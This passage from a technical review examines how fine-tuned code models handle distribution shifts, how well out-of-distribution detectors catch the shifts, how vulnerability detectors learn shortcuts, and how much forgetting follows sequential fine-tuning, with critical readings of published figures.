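All three return the same average for any non-empty list. Each rewritten program is compared with its original, so a lower score can't come from a harder set of programs. However, real programmers might never write code like the rewritten versions. Splitting existing code is more realistic, but the held-out part may be harder or easier than the rest for reasons unrelated to the split.

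### What the first divisions showed

In CodeS, unusual tokens and unusual syntax reduced accuracy more than new authors or later dates did, and networks trained from scratch lost the most. On Python75, the dataset of 75 problems, a small network that reads a program as an unordered bag of tokens lost 48.85 points of accuracy under the token shift, while CodeBERT lost 1.59. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training on several programming languages. But RoBERTa, a model pre-trained on English text, lost only 3.26 points, so most of the advantage must come from something else, perhaps pre-training of any kind or the larger network.

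Contest solutions are short and self-contained, so we can learn little from them about how code differs between companies. In *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues (2023) divided JavaScript functions from GitHub by organisation, project and folder. They gave a 700-million-weight version of CodeT5 up to 32 examples to learn from, either from the project it would be tested on or from elsewhere. When the model summarised functions in English, it achieved a BLEU of 16.82 with 32 examples from the same project and 5.79 with 32 from elsewhere. The gap was much smaller when it wrote the functions, with a CodeBLEU of 18.62 against 14.67.

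Arakelyan and colleagues suggest that CodeT5 was too weak at writing code for the shift to make much difference. The results for Codex, a far larger model, fit this explanation. With eight examples in its prompt, Codex had a CodeBLEU of 24.64 when the examples came from the same project, compared with 17.47 when they came from elsewhere. The large gap in summaries may also come from the stock phrases that comments within a project often share. Repeating these phrases raises a model's BLEU score, so part of what CodeT5 learned from the 32 examples was probably the project's usual wording.

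*CodeS+* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added finer divisions based on the complexity of a program's elements. One example is the number of nodes in its control-flow graph, a diagram of the orders in which its parts can run. The pre-trained models tested again lost significant accuracy, and remedies based on further fine-tuning helped only a little.

### Five models, seven tasks and five shifts

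The broadest evidence comes from Shi, Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned RoBERTa, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and PLBART (another encoder-decoder) on ordinary training data, then tested each on an ordinary test set and a shifted one of the same size. For contest problems, they used the divisions from CodeS. For code search, repair, defect detection and clone detection, they rewrote the test programs automatically. A "syntax shift" is therefore a person's unusual solution in the first three rows of the table below, and an automatic rewrite in the other rows.

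The table gives the range of score changes across the models, in points. Clone detection means deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and F1 combines precision and recall, as explained below.

| Task | Measure | Token shift | Syntax shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the problem, Java (250 problems) | Accuracy | −6.31 to −10.99 | −6.40 to −12.27 |
| Naming the problem, Python (75) | Accuracy | −1.68 to −4.64 | −12.62 to −15.69 |
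| Naming the problem, Python (800) | Accuracy | −8.15 to −9.91 | +1.23 to +2.06 |
| Defect detection, C | F1 | −0.75 to −8.55 | −0.55 to +3.25 |
| Clone detection, Java | F1 | −1.48 to −4.87 | −0.35 to +0.12 |
| Code search, Java | MRR | −11.94 to −19.55 | −0.19 to +0.20 |
| Code search, Python | MRR | −30.41 to −41.35 | −0.62 to −1.18 |
| Repair, short methods | Exact match | −2.81 to −5.76 | −10.56 to −10.87 |
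| Repair, medium methods | Exact match | −2.08 to −5.53 | −6.91 to −7.90 |

All five models date from 2019 to 2021 and are small enough that the experiments ran on one 24 GB graphics card. Shi, Chen and colleagues did not test large decoder-only models, the design behind most current coding assistants. Their results show which kinds of change can hurt a fine-tuned model, but the amount of damage may be quite different in a model a hundred times larger.

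Token changes damaged **code search** most. On Python, RoBERTa's mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the right function's position in the results, fell from 59.57% to 18.22%. The share of queries with the right function among the first five results fell from 84.75% to 28.14%. This is probably because a search model relies heavily on words shared between the query and the code. The query "average price of all items" matches `total`, `item` and `items` in the first version of the function above, but the renamed version lacks those names. Rewriting the syntax leaves the names in place and hardly affects search. The drop was smaller in Java than in Python, possibly because Java declarations name a type for each variable, and those words remain when the variable is renamed.

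The drop in search may be somewhat exaggerated. On the unchanged Python test, RoBERTa ranked the right function first for only 37.91% of queries. Its MRR could reach 59.57% only if the right function came second for at least another fifth of them, which is unusual for a search engine. Near-copies among the candidates would produce this pattern. If the candidates included both the original and the rewritten version of each function, the model had to rank the rewritten version above the original to get full credit.

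In **program repair**, by contrast, syntax changes do more harm than token changes. They lowered CodeT5's exact-match rate on short repairs by 10.87 points, about half of the original 21.90%. A repair model has to reproduce most of the method it receives, including the unfamiliar syntax. Exact match may overstate this loss too, since a model that fixed the bug but rewrote an unfamiliar loop in a familiar form would score zero.

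In **defect detection**, the syntax shift raised CodeBERT's recall (the share of vulnerable functions that it flags) by 36.58 points and lowered its precision (the share of flagged functions that are really vulnerable) by 18.07. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, moved by only 0.22. The model must have started to flag far more functions, even though rewriting the code was supposed to leave every vulnerability as it was. Programmers would have many more warnings to check, so the small change in F1 does not show that the model is robust.

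The largest drops, in **translation between Java and C#**, are the least informative. Exact match fell by 64.30 to 67.70 points, to zero in every case, under what Shi, Chen and colleagues call a language shift. Apparently they took a model fine-tuned to translate Java into C# and had it translate C# into Java. The model was never trained on that task, so its failure is weak evidence about robustness to unfamiliar code. CodeT5 still scored 41.91 on CodeBLEU, presumably because the two languages look so much alike.

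**Author and date** mattered little in the contest data. New authors raised or lowered accuracy by at most 1.15 points, and accuracy was 1.08 to 1.59 points higher on newer solutions to the 75 Python problems. This fits the CodeS results of 2022 for pre-trained models. Code from other people can do more damage outside contests. Contestants who solve the same problem write programs with the same purpose and use few libraries, while a new project brings new libraries, names and conventions, and Arakelyan and colleagues found larger effects there. Dates also matter more when an API changes. On 134 tasks that required updated Python functions, CodeT5's pass@1 dropped by 5.94 points, or about eight tasks, and PLBART's rose by 2.40 points, or about three tasks.

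### Why the same shift can hurt one dataset and help another

Shi, Chen and colleagues infer that a shift does damage when it changes the information the task depends on. This explains why renaming hurts search more than it hurts clone detection, where a model can compare the structure of the two programs. But it can't explain the results for the task of naming contest problems. Syntax shifts lowered scores by 12.62 to 15.69 points with 75 Python problems but raised them by 1.23 to 2.06 points with 800, even though the task, the language and the method of creating the shift were the same.

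The contrast between the two datasets is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger dataset has 48,000 test programs, and all five models improved on it. Hu and colleagues found the same contrast in 2022, when CodeBERT lost 12.48 points on the smaller dataset and gained 1.58 on the larger.

The recipe probably selects different kinds of program from each dataset. It picks solutions whose syntax trees are far from the others, and Hu and colleagues measure that distance by counting the groupings that appear in one tree but not the other. Unless they correct for size, long programs will tend to count as distant because they contain more groupings. A long solution gives the model more evidence about which problem it solves, so a test set full of long programs could be easier than an ordinary one. If the distant solutions instead take an unusual approach to the problem, they should be harder. Checking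 the lengths of the held-out programs would be a quick first test of this explanation.

The name of a shift is therefore a poor guide to its severity. "Syntax shift" describes how researchers selected or altered the programs, but the severity depends on whether the model needs the altered feature or can use other clues.

### Does robustness to one change predict robustness to another?

The results of Shi, Chen and colleagues give little support for the idea that a model that handles one kind of change well will handle others well, so a developer who tests a model on renamed variables has little reason to trust it on a new project. CodeT5 lost the least performance of the five models when renaming made Python search harder, but it lost the most under the token shift with 800 contest problems. GraphCodeBERT lost about half as much as CodeBERT under the syntax shift in Java, but the two were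 almost level on Python75.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied the question more directly, though with English sentences instead of code. They fine-tuned two families of language models, with 2.7 to 32 billion weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. The difficulty is that a better model tends to do better everywhere, which makes any two test sets look related. So at each checkpoint t of a training run they predicted the score on test set d from the ordinary score, and kept the remainder:

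eₜ(d) = shifted scoreₜ(d) − f_d(ordinary scoreₜ).

A positive remainder means that the model did better on that test set than expected from its ordinary score. Correlating the remainders for each pair of test sets revealed no general pattern. The remainders for two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent.

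Boglioni and colleagues trained one model, OPT with 30 billion weights, on one dataset, and it scored 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, where guessing gives 50%. Either test alone would have been misleading. They used at most 128 training examples, so their models may have been less stable than models fine-tuned on tens of thousands. Still, nothing in the results for code suggests that models behave more simply there, and a developer would do better to test each change that matters than to rely on one robustness score.

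### How a detector decides that code is unfamiliar

Even when a model can't handle a change in code, it may be possible to detect the change. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input by how similar it appears to the training data, and a system can refuse inputs that score below a threshold or pass them to a person. Common detectors calculate this score from values the model already computes. Suppose a classifier gives each class k a raw score zₖ.

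*Confidence-based* detectors turn these scores into probabilities and take the highest:

confidence = maxₖ pₖ, where pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Low confidence counts as a sign of unfamiliar input. *Energy-based* detectors use the overall size of the raw scores, which the probabilities discard:

energy = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

With two classes, raw scores of 10 and 5 give the same confidence as scores of 3 and −2, about 99.3%. Their energies differ, at about −10 and −3, and the higher energy, −3, indicates the less familiar input.

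*Distance-based* detectors ignore the answer and look at h, the list of numbers by which the network represents the program internally. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far h lies from the average μₖ of the nearest class in the training data:

distance = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ).

C is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the training examples spread in each direction. A step in a direction where they vary a lot adds less to the distance. Another version measures the distance to the nearest training examples.

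The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen shifted one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

### Large errors, weak signals

Shi, Chen and colleagues tried nine detectors on the classification tasks. Under the syntax shift, the detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 53.59% to 58.50%. Set to keep 95% of ordinary programs, the best detector would reject only 10.6% of the shifted ones, compared with 5% for rejecting at random. Given these results and the loss of up to 15.69 points of accuracy, the researchers conclude that existing detectors can't be relied on to catch failures.

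The contrast is weaker than it looks because the AUROC figures are averages over five datasets, and on three of them the syntax shift either barely lowered the models' overall scores or raised them. Scores fell by 12.62 to 15.69 points on only one dataset.

There is also an arithmetical reason why harm and detectability can separate. Suppose a shift makes a model fail on a fraction d of programs that it would otherwise have classified correctly, and leaves the rest looking ordinary. Imagine a detector that gives every newly failing program a lower score than any ordinary program, but can't tell the other shifted programs from ordinary ones. Its AUROC would be

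d · 1 + (1 − d) · ½ = ½ + d/2.

With d = 0.157, a detector that caught every new error would still reach an AUROC of only 57.9%, because most of the shifted programs cause no new errors. AUROC falls when the detector fails to flag shifted programs that the model handles correctly. Testing whether detectors catch errors would require comparing their scores on right and wrong answers instead of on ordinary and shifted inputs.

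The older CodeS results suggest that a confidence detector works better on shifts that reduce accuracy more, at least in a small convolutional network trained from scratch. Hu and colleagues report ten combinations of dataset and shift in which the model could in principle still answer correctly. The confidence detector's AUROC ranged from 82.82%, where accuracy fell by 36.46 points, down to 48.20%, where accuracy fell by 0.06 points. Ranking the ten combinations by accuracy loss gives the same order as ranking them by AUROC, except for one neighbouring pair. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC stayed below 58% in all ten. But Shi, Chen and colleagues found that Mahalanobis did better than confidence on pre-trained models, most clearly under the token shift (66.28% against 57.12%), so a detector that works for one kind of model may be a poor choice for another.

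Detectors can also pick up harmless changes. ODIN, a refinement of the confidence detector, distinguished code by new authors from code by old ones on Python75 with an AUROC of 83.23%, although accuracy hardly changed. It also reached 62.83% on a random split, where there was nothing to detect, so part of its success must be an artefact. Still, a programmer's habits can be visible in code without making it harder to classify.

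Detection worked best where the signal was closely tied to the task. In code search, the similarity between the query and its best match separated renamed functions from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 87.28%. Renaming removes the words that the match depends on, which both causes the errors and makes them detectable. For translation, one signal reached 99.25%, but it measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so it can't be computed when the model is in use and the correct answer is unknown.

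### Teaching a detector what to look for

In *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yan, Duong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT to give matching comments and functions similar representations, and used the similarity as a familiarity score. They tested it on Stack Overflow questions and answers, comments paired with the wrong function, comments with some words shuffled, and functions in which a tool had replaced one variable with another. For Python, the AUROC was 99.85% for mismatched pairs and 86.60% for Stack Overflow, but 49.17%, about chance, for functions with a wrong variable. Changing one variable leaves nearly every token unchanged, so the function still resembles its comment. A few examples of the expected change can greatly improve detection.

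Yan and colleagues then replaced 1% of the training data with examples of each change, 4% in all, and added a small classifier to recognise them. The AUROC now exceeded 91% for every change in both Python and Java. However, the test bugs came from the same tool as the training bugs, so the detector had learned to recognise a known kind of error. Its success is little evidence that it would detect changes nobody has anticipated.

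The improved detector helped in search. When Yan and colleagues replaced 15% of the Python test pairs with shifted ones, the MRR of an ordinary GraphCodeBERT model fell from 69.20% to 65.85%. Their own model scored 73.10% on the pairs its detector let through, higher than its 69.69% on the original test set. They think the detector also removed ordinary pairs of poor quality. Refusing difficult queries raises the score on the rest, so such a score should be reported with the share of queries refused.

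### Detecting wrong programs instead of unfamiliar ones

Klassert's master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), tests whether a model's internal state reveals if the program it wrote is correct. Four recent open-weight models wrote programs for two benchmarks, whose tests labelled each program right or wrong. Klassert then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers in the model's final layer at a single token, to predict the label, and tested it on problems not used in training. AUROC here is the probability that a correct program scores higher than an incorrect one.

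On LiveCodeBench's contest-style problems, the best single-token probes scored 85% to 90%, depending on the model. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks require software libraries, they scored only 64% to 73% when the model received short instructions. Probes trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench scored 73% to 82%, so part of what they had learned carried over to another kind of task. Probes trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench scored 58% to 65%, which is above chance but of limited use.

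Smaller changes of subject mattered less. Klassert held out one area of BigCodeBench at a time, such as networking or cryptography, and found that the best probe lost at most 2.2 points on average compared with one trained on all areas. These transfer figures slightly overstate how well the probes transfer, because each comes from whichever of six versions of the probe did best.

The probes do better than the detectors of Shi, Chen and colleagues partly because they predict whether the model's answer is correct, not whether its input is unfamiliar. A shifted program that the model handles well counts against a detector if it goes unflagged, but the probe should treat it like any other correct answer. Klassert's models are also larger and much newer, and they had not first been fine-tuned on a narrow dataset. It remains to be tested whether such a probe still works after fine-tuning has changed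 the layers it reads. The probe also needs programs already labelled by tests, which a company with an unusual codebase may not have.

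## Do models fine-tuned on labelled code learn the task or a shortcut?

A fine-tuned model can fail on new code even if it has lost no knowledge, because it may have learned something other than the task from the labels. A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, and a model that relies on one is taking a shortcut. Researchers have looked for shortcuts most thoroughly in vulnerability detection, where a model labels a function as vulnerable or safe.

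### One missing check

This C function copies `len` bytes into a block of 16:

```c
char *ff_copy_tag(const char *src, size_t len) {
    char *buf = av_malloc(16);
    if (!buf)
        return NULL;
    memcpy(buf, src, len);
    return buf;
}
```

If `len` is more than 16, `memcpy` writes past the end of the block, which an attacker may be able to exploit. A programmer could fix the function by making it return `NULL` at the top when `len > 16`.

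A model could label this function correctly without noticing the missing check. If vulnerable functions in the training data often have a variable called `buf`, the name predicts the label. The call to `av_malloc` may predict it too, because code that allocates memory has more chances for memory errors. The prefix `ff_`, a naming convention of the video project FFmpeg, also predicts the label if the dataset's FFmpeg functions are vulnerable more often than the rest. The repaired function keeps all three features, so a model that relied on them would flag it as vulnerable too.

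Training does not favour the real cause over these features. Suppose a classifier multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results, and turns the sum into a probability p that the function is vulnerable. With y = 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe, the slope of the loss L is

∂L/∂wᵢ = (p − y) · xᵢ.

At p = 0.5, the error p − y for a vulnerable function is −0.5. Once the shortcuts have raised p to 0.95, the error is −0.05, and training pushes the model towards using the missing check only a tenth as strongly. The push stays strong only on functions where the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

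The right label can also depend on code the model never receives. The function above is harmless if every caller makes sure that `len` is at most 16. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) examined 300 functions labelled vulnerable and confirmed that 151 of them were. Confirming each of the 151 required information from outside the function, such as its callers. Without that information, a model is more likely to rely on shortcuts, but it can also score above chance by using real evidence such as a missing check, even though a caller might have made the check unnecessary.

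### Scoring well without finding the bug

Risse and colleagues also trained a simple classifier using only how many times each word occurs in a function. On three popular datasets, it scored about as well as the best published models. These datasets therefore contain shortcuts, though this does not prove that larger models use them.

Wrong labels provide stronger evidence. Researchers usually label a function as vulnerable if a commit that fixed a vulnerability changed it, but such commits also change harmless functions, for instance to pass an extra argument. Risse and colleagues checked 100 "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions drawn from public vulnerability reports, and confirmed only 39. A perfect detector would therefore flag about 39% of the functions with that label, so its F1 could not exceed 2 × 0.39 / 1.39 ≈ 56%. The best published model scores 96.46%,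 so it must be predicting many of the wrong labels, which understanding vulnerabilities could not help it do. Duplicate functions may explain part of the score, since a model can memorise a label and repeat it.

Models may also rely on the code's layout. LineVul, a detector based on CodeBERT, has a published F1 of 91% on BigVul. In *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023) retrained it with a single space between all tokens, so that every model in their study received the same input. Its F1 was then 39.46%. The change in whitespace is the most likely cause, although other details of the training may have differed too.

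They also counted code elements in statements where a vulnerability could occur, such as memory allocation, pointer access and arithmetic. Vulnerable functions in BigVul averaged 146.2 of these elements, and safe ones averaged 50.3. Longer functions naturally contain more, so the difference may partly reflect length, which a model could use as a shortcut just as well. In D2A, a dataset that contrasts buggy functions with fixed ones, the averages were nearly equal, at 111.1 and 111.4. The four models they tested on D2A had F1 scores of 57.19% to 68.22%. About 53% of D2A's functions are vulnerable, so flagging every function as vulnerable would give an F1 score of about 70%.

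### Unseen projects, rewritten code and repaired functions

*DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested whether vulnerability detectors work on new projects. It combined its new dataset with five older ones, held out 95 projects and fine-tuned models on the rest. The F1 score of CodeT5 Small, a model with 60 million weights, fell from 49% on seen projects to 9.4% on unseen ones.

Part of such a drop occurs because vulnerabilities are rarer in the unseen projects, which lowers precision. The published accuracy figures imply that about 3.6% of the functions from those projects were labelled vulnerable, compared with 7.9% in a random split of the data, where the same kind of model had an F1 of 45.1%. If the model had kept its random-split error rates on the unseen projects, its F1 would still have fallen to about 34%. But it also found only 7.2% of the vulnerabilities, compared with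 42.2% in the random split, and their rarity cannot explain that.

Chen, Ding and colleagues say the cause is unclear and suggest that the models may have learned patterns specific to certain projects. Drawing training examples equally from every project lowered F1 on unseen projects to 8.4%. Giving vulnerable examples more weight in the loss raised it to 17.2%, still far below the score on seen projects.

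A new project differs from old ones in many ways, including the kinds of bug it contains. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) tested narrower changes. It fine-tuned six models, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on the defect-detection data in CodeXGLUE and applied 11 rewrites that preserve the code's behaviour. Average accuracy fell by 2.5 points from 65.7%. The drop is small, but answering "safe" every time would already score about 54%.

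Renaming parameters or the function changed accuracy by about a point or less, so names were not an important shortcut for these models. Pasting code from the training set into a comment lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 11.5 points, even though comments never run. When Risse and Böhme applied the same rewrite to the training data, the models recovered 69% of the lost accuracy on average. When they trained on one rewrite and tested on another, the loss grew to 3.2 points, so the models had learned to handle a particular rewrite rather than to ignore irrelevant code.

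The hardest test paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version. The six models averaged 43.4% accuracy after training on the ordinary data. A model that ignored the repair would label both versions the same and score 50%, and three of the six came close to that. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so it must have labelled the vulnerable version safe and the repaired one vulnerable in at least 41% of pairs. It evidently distinguished many of the versions using a feature that led it to the wrong label. That feature might be length or formatting, because repairs tend to add code, and Risse and Böhme extracted the repaired versions themselves but took the vulnerable ones from an existing dataset. Training on such pairs raised average accuracy to only 59.8%.

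### Do models use the code that causes the bug?

Steenhoek and colleagues tried to observe directly what four fine-tuned models relied on. They used interpretability tools and the models' attention scores to find the set M of influential code elements, then compared it with the set B of elements relevant to the bug:

overlap = |M ∩ B| / |M ∪ B|.

Most models had an overlap below 50% with the statements where a vulnerability could occur. The median overlap with the complete paths by which a bug arises, as reported by the program analyser Infer, was below 7%. A low overlap does not prove that a model learned a shortcut, because a bug path can be long. If a path had 100 elements and a model relied on the seven that mattered, the overlap would be 7%. But D2A's labels came from Infer's reports, so using those paths should have helped models trained on D2A predict the labels.

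The researchers then marked the potentially vulnerable statements in the input. This improved F1 in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 9.57 points. They conclude that models benefit from information about the causes of bugs. The marks may also have made a shortcut easier to use, since the number of such statements predicts the label in three of the four datasets.

### The same tests on larger models

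The models in the 2023 studies were small, but progress since then is hard to see in the published scores. Ristea, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *Direction for Detection*, surveyed 87 influential works and found no clear upward trend in F1 on the three most popular datasets. Of these works, 86% predict only whether code is vulnerable, not which type of vulnerability it has, and 63% work on single functions.

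In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the main tests with five models of about 7 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on vulnerable functions mixed with either unrelated safe functions or repaired versions of the same functions. The table shows the percentage of functions that each of two models flagged as vulnerable.

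| Safe functions in training → in test | Qwen3-8B: vulnerable | Qwen3-8B: safe | Llama-3.1-8B: vulnerable | Llama-3.1-8B: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated → unrelated | 84.4 | 22.8 | 85.0 | 23.7 |
| Unrelated → repaired | 97.5 | 94.4 | 97.0 | 94.4 |
| Repaired → repaired | 72.4 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 67.6 |

Models trained with unrelated safe functions flagged nearly every repaired function. Their F1 on this test was still about 72%, close to the score for flagging every function, so the failure would not have been clear from F1 alone.

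The 94% figure probably overstates the shortcut, because the model may have flagged repaired functions that looked like vulnerable ones it had memorised. The two datasets share their vulnerable functions, but the same trained model flagged 84% of the vulnerable functions in the first test and 97% in the second, so the two tests must contain different ones. Many of those in the second test were therefore probably in the training data. The last row avoids this problem, but even after training on repaired functions, Qwen3-8B flagged vulnerable functions only ten percentage points more often than repaired ones.

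The models did better when a repair changed more of the code. In a separate run with strict pairs, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 53.8% for nearly identical versions and 64.1% for the group with the largest differences. Huang and colleagues regard this as a sign that models rely on the amount of changed text, but they acknowledge that small repairs are harder for anyone to recognise. Larger models still had this weakness, as rewrites that preserve behaviour lowered their F1 by 3.9 to 7.2 points.

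All these models judged a single function without running it. An agent that can read the function's callers and test an exploit has information these models lacked, so these results are weak evidence of its limits.

### Are the data and the short inputs to blame?

The main reply, *Data and Context Matter* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2025), attributes much of the drop on unseen code to wrong labels, duplicates, unbalanced classes and short inputs. Wrong labels are a problem, though estimates of how common they are differ. Risse and Böhme (2023) checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable and confirmed that 68 were. A year later, Risse and colleagues confirmed 47 of 100 from the same source.

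Safdar and colleagues built VulGate, a dataset of 236,663 functions. They merged older datasets, removed duplicates and mislabelled samples, added recent vulnerabilities and balanced the vulnerable and safe classes. They also included many "hard negatives", safe functions that closely resemble vulnerable ones. For example, a safe function may call `strncpy` with a size limit where the vulnerable one calls `strcpy`.

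Input length was the only suspected cause varied separately. On BigVul, a version of UniXcoder with extra pre-training on C, C++ and C# scored an F1 of 88.8% with a 512-token input limit and 94.7% with a 1,024-token limit. A model can't detect that a check is missing from code beyond the end of its input. But this comparison used familiar data with unreliable labels, so it does not show that longer inputs reduce the drop on new code. The other suspected causes changed together in VulGate, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

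The final tests used functions that Safdar and colleagues had kept out of training. PrimeVul is another cleaned collection of real vulnerabilities, and the last set is code that the language model Claude wrote and security experts checked.

| Test set | Vulnerable / safe | UniXcoder precision | UniXcoder recall | UniXcoder F1 | CodeBERT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 7,422 / 7,164 | 87.1 | 91.3 | 89.1 | 87.0 |
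| Linux, 2024–2025 | 78 / 1,805 | 93.7 | 64.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 |
| Written by Claude | 150 / 150 | 92.0 | 50.0 | 64.8 | 17.3 |

UniXcoder's F1 was about six points lower on PrimeVul than on BigVul. Safdar and colleagues contrast this with an earlier benchmark, where its F1 fell from 65.5% on BigVul to 21.4% on PrimeVul. But the full PrimeVul dataset has about 33 safe functions for every vulnerable one, while their test set has about one. The precision and recall in the table imply that UniXcoder flagged 14% of the safe functions as vulnerable. If it flagged the same share in the full dataset, most of its warnings would be false and its F1 would be about 28%. Most of the apparent improvement over 21.4% therefore seems to come from balancing the test set.

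The Linux result is more encouraging because vulnerabilities were rare in that test. UniXcoder found 50 of the 78 and raised only about three false alarms. But Linux supplied more fixes to DiverseVul than any other project, and VulGate includes DiverseVul, so the model had probably trained on older Linux code. PrimeVul also draws on earlier datasets. Neither test is as demanding as holding out whole projects. In Claude's code, UniXcoder missed half the vulnerabilities.

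UniXcoder reached an F1 of 88.9% on VulGate's own test set, despite the hard negatives, while Huang and colleagues' much larger models could barely separate vulnerable functions from repaired ones. Better labels may explain some of the difference. The hard negatives may also be easier than they sound, because a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that two functions differ only in the bug. Testing the VulGate models on strict pairs would help settle this.

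### Training on more than the label

A label marks a function as vulnerable but doesn't explain why. In *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2024) tried to teach the model the reason as well. Their system, VulLLM, fine-tunes a large language model on three tasks: labelling a function, finding the vulnerable lines and explaining the vulnerability. The researchers took the vulnerable lines from those that a repair deleted. GPT-4 wrote the explanations using the repair and the public description of the vulnerability, and the researchers discarded explanations with the wrong verdict.

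VulLLM improved F1 over UniXcoder by 8% across six datasets and by 8.58% on the four that were out-of-distribution. Under attacks that alter the code to mislead the model, the improvement was 68.08%.

VulLLM therefore seems to depend less on features that such attacks change, but the comparison doesn't show that the extra tasks are the reason. VulLLM uses much larger models than UniXcoder, and Du and colleagues also randomly replaced 10% of the identifiers in its training code, which trains it directly against attacks that rename identifiers. Risse and Böhme found that such training may not help with other kinds of change.

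Huang and colleagues tested explanations more directly by fine-tuning the same models with and without reasoning written by a stronger model. When models were trained with reasoning, rewriting the code lowered F1 by at most slightly more than one point. The benefit was less clear on repaired functions, because reasoning mostly made Llama-3.1-8B flag fewer functions, both repaired and vulnerable. When the training data contained unrelated safe functions, adding reasoning reduced the share of repaired functions it flagged from 94.4% to 64.6%, but also reduced the share of vulnerable functions it flagged from 97.0% to 69.4%. The difference between the two rates grew from 2.6 points to 4.8. When the training data contained repaired functions, reasoning narrowed the difference from 10.0 points to 5.9.

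### Why a shortcut is not forgetting

A model that relies on a shortcut may still have every ability it had before fine-tuning. It could still output, when prompted, that `memcpy` does not check the size of its destination, while basing its label on `av_malloc`. Restoring knowledge from pre-training would not correct that label, because the training data would still reward the shortcut.

In the test by Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, reasoning step by step, flagged 28.2% of vulnerable functions and 24.8% of repaired ones before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on vulnerable and repaired functions with explanations, it flagged 49.3% and 43.0%. The model had shown very little ability to tell the two apart before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did not destroy that ability, since the difference grew from 3.4 points to 6.3.

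## How much ability at other coding work does fine-tuning cost?

Huang and colleagues tested the model both before and after fine-tuning, so they could check whether fine-tuning had destroyed an ability. Measuring how fine-tuning affects other coding work requires the same comparison, on tasks that the fine-tuning data left out. The results range from losses of nearly 50 points to clear gains, and much of this variation comes from the answer format that the tests expect.

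### Five sets of APIs, learned in turn

Weyssow and colleagues believed they were the first to study code models fine-tuned repeatedly on unfamiliar data. Their five datasets cover general Java utilities, security, Android, the web framework Spring and Google's library Guava. Each is built around ten interfaces absent from the models' pre-training data. They fine-tuned a decoder (110 million weights) and an encoder (125 million) on the five datasets in sequence, starting each round from the weights produced by the previous one.

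In the easier of two tasks, the model predicts the name of the next API call. After `MessageDigest.`, for example, the answer might be `getInstance`. In the harder task, it writes the whole usage, including the interface and the parameters. Forgetting is the difference between two scores on the same test:

Fₖ = Mᵢ(Dᵢ) − Mₖ(Dᵢ), with i < k.

Mᵢ(Dᵢ) is the model's score on domain i immediately after training on that domain, and Mₖ(Dᵢ) is its score on the same domain after a later round k. The decoder's accuracy on the general calls fell from 57.37% after the first round to 51.73% after the fifth, so its forgetting was 5.64 percentage points.

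The table shows the decoder's score on the unseen APIs in each domain before any fine-tuning, then the points lost by the end of the fifth round. The decoder's overall score on these APIs before fine-tuning was 40.82%, compared with 72.88% on ordinary code. Guava came last, so no later round could make the models forget it.

| Domain, in order | Decoder's starting score, calls (%) | Decoder's loss, calls | Decoder's loss, whole usages | Encoder's loss, calls | Encoder's loss, whole usages |
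|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 49.91 | 5.64 | 13.00 | 10.99 | 11.80 |
| Security | 53.72 | 6.71 | 13.55 | 23.38 | 22.74 |
| Android | 23.78 | 6.77 | 10.68 | 11.15 | 11.91 |
| Web | 30.72 | 1.80 | 5.09 | 10.99 | 7.23 |
| Guava | 37.54 | – | – | – | – |

On single calls, the decoder lost at most 6.77 points and the encoder up to 23.38. The decoder was less stable on whole usages, and on the general domain it lost more than the encoder. Losses did not grow steadily with each round. The encoder lost 25 points on security calls in the next round, then recovered about two over the following two rounds.

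These losses are in what the models learned from earlier rounds of fine-tuning, not from pre-training. Weyssow and colleagues report scores on ordinary Java only from before fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning lowered those scores.

Fine-tuning on the general domain raised the decoder's score on that domain's calls from 49.91% to 57.37%, and the later rounds lowered it to 51.73%. Its score on security calls rose from 53.72% to 60.93%, then fell to 54.22%. The decoder lost most of its gains on calls but never fell below its starting scores. It may have fallen below its starting score on whole usages. Its whole-usage score on the general domain averaged 37.32% over the five rounds, so a fall of 13 points probably left it near or below its original 34.29%. The encoder could not write code before fine-tuning, so it has no starting score to compare with.

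Replaying old examples and penalising changes to important weights both reduced the loss of ability. But even the larger of these two models is tiny by today's standards, and a company would rarely fine-tune on five unrelated libraries in a row. More often, it fine-tunes a strong public model once on its own code.

### A company's C++ against public benchmarks

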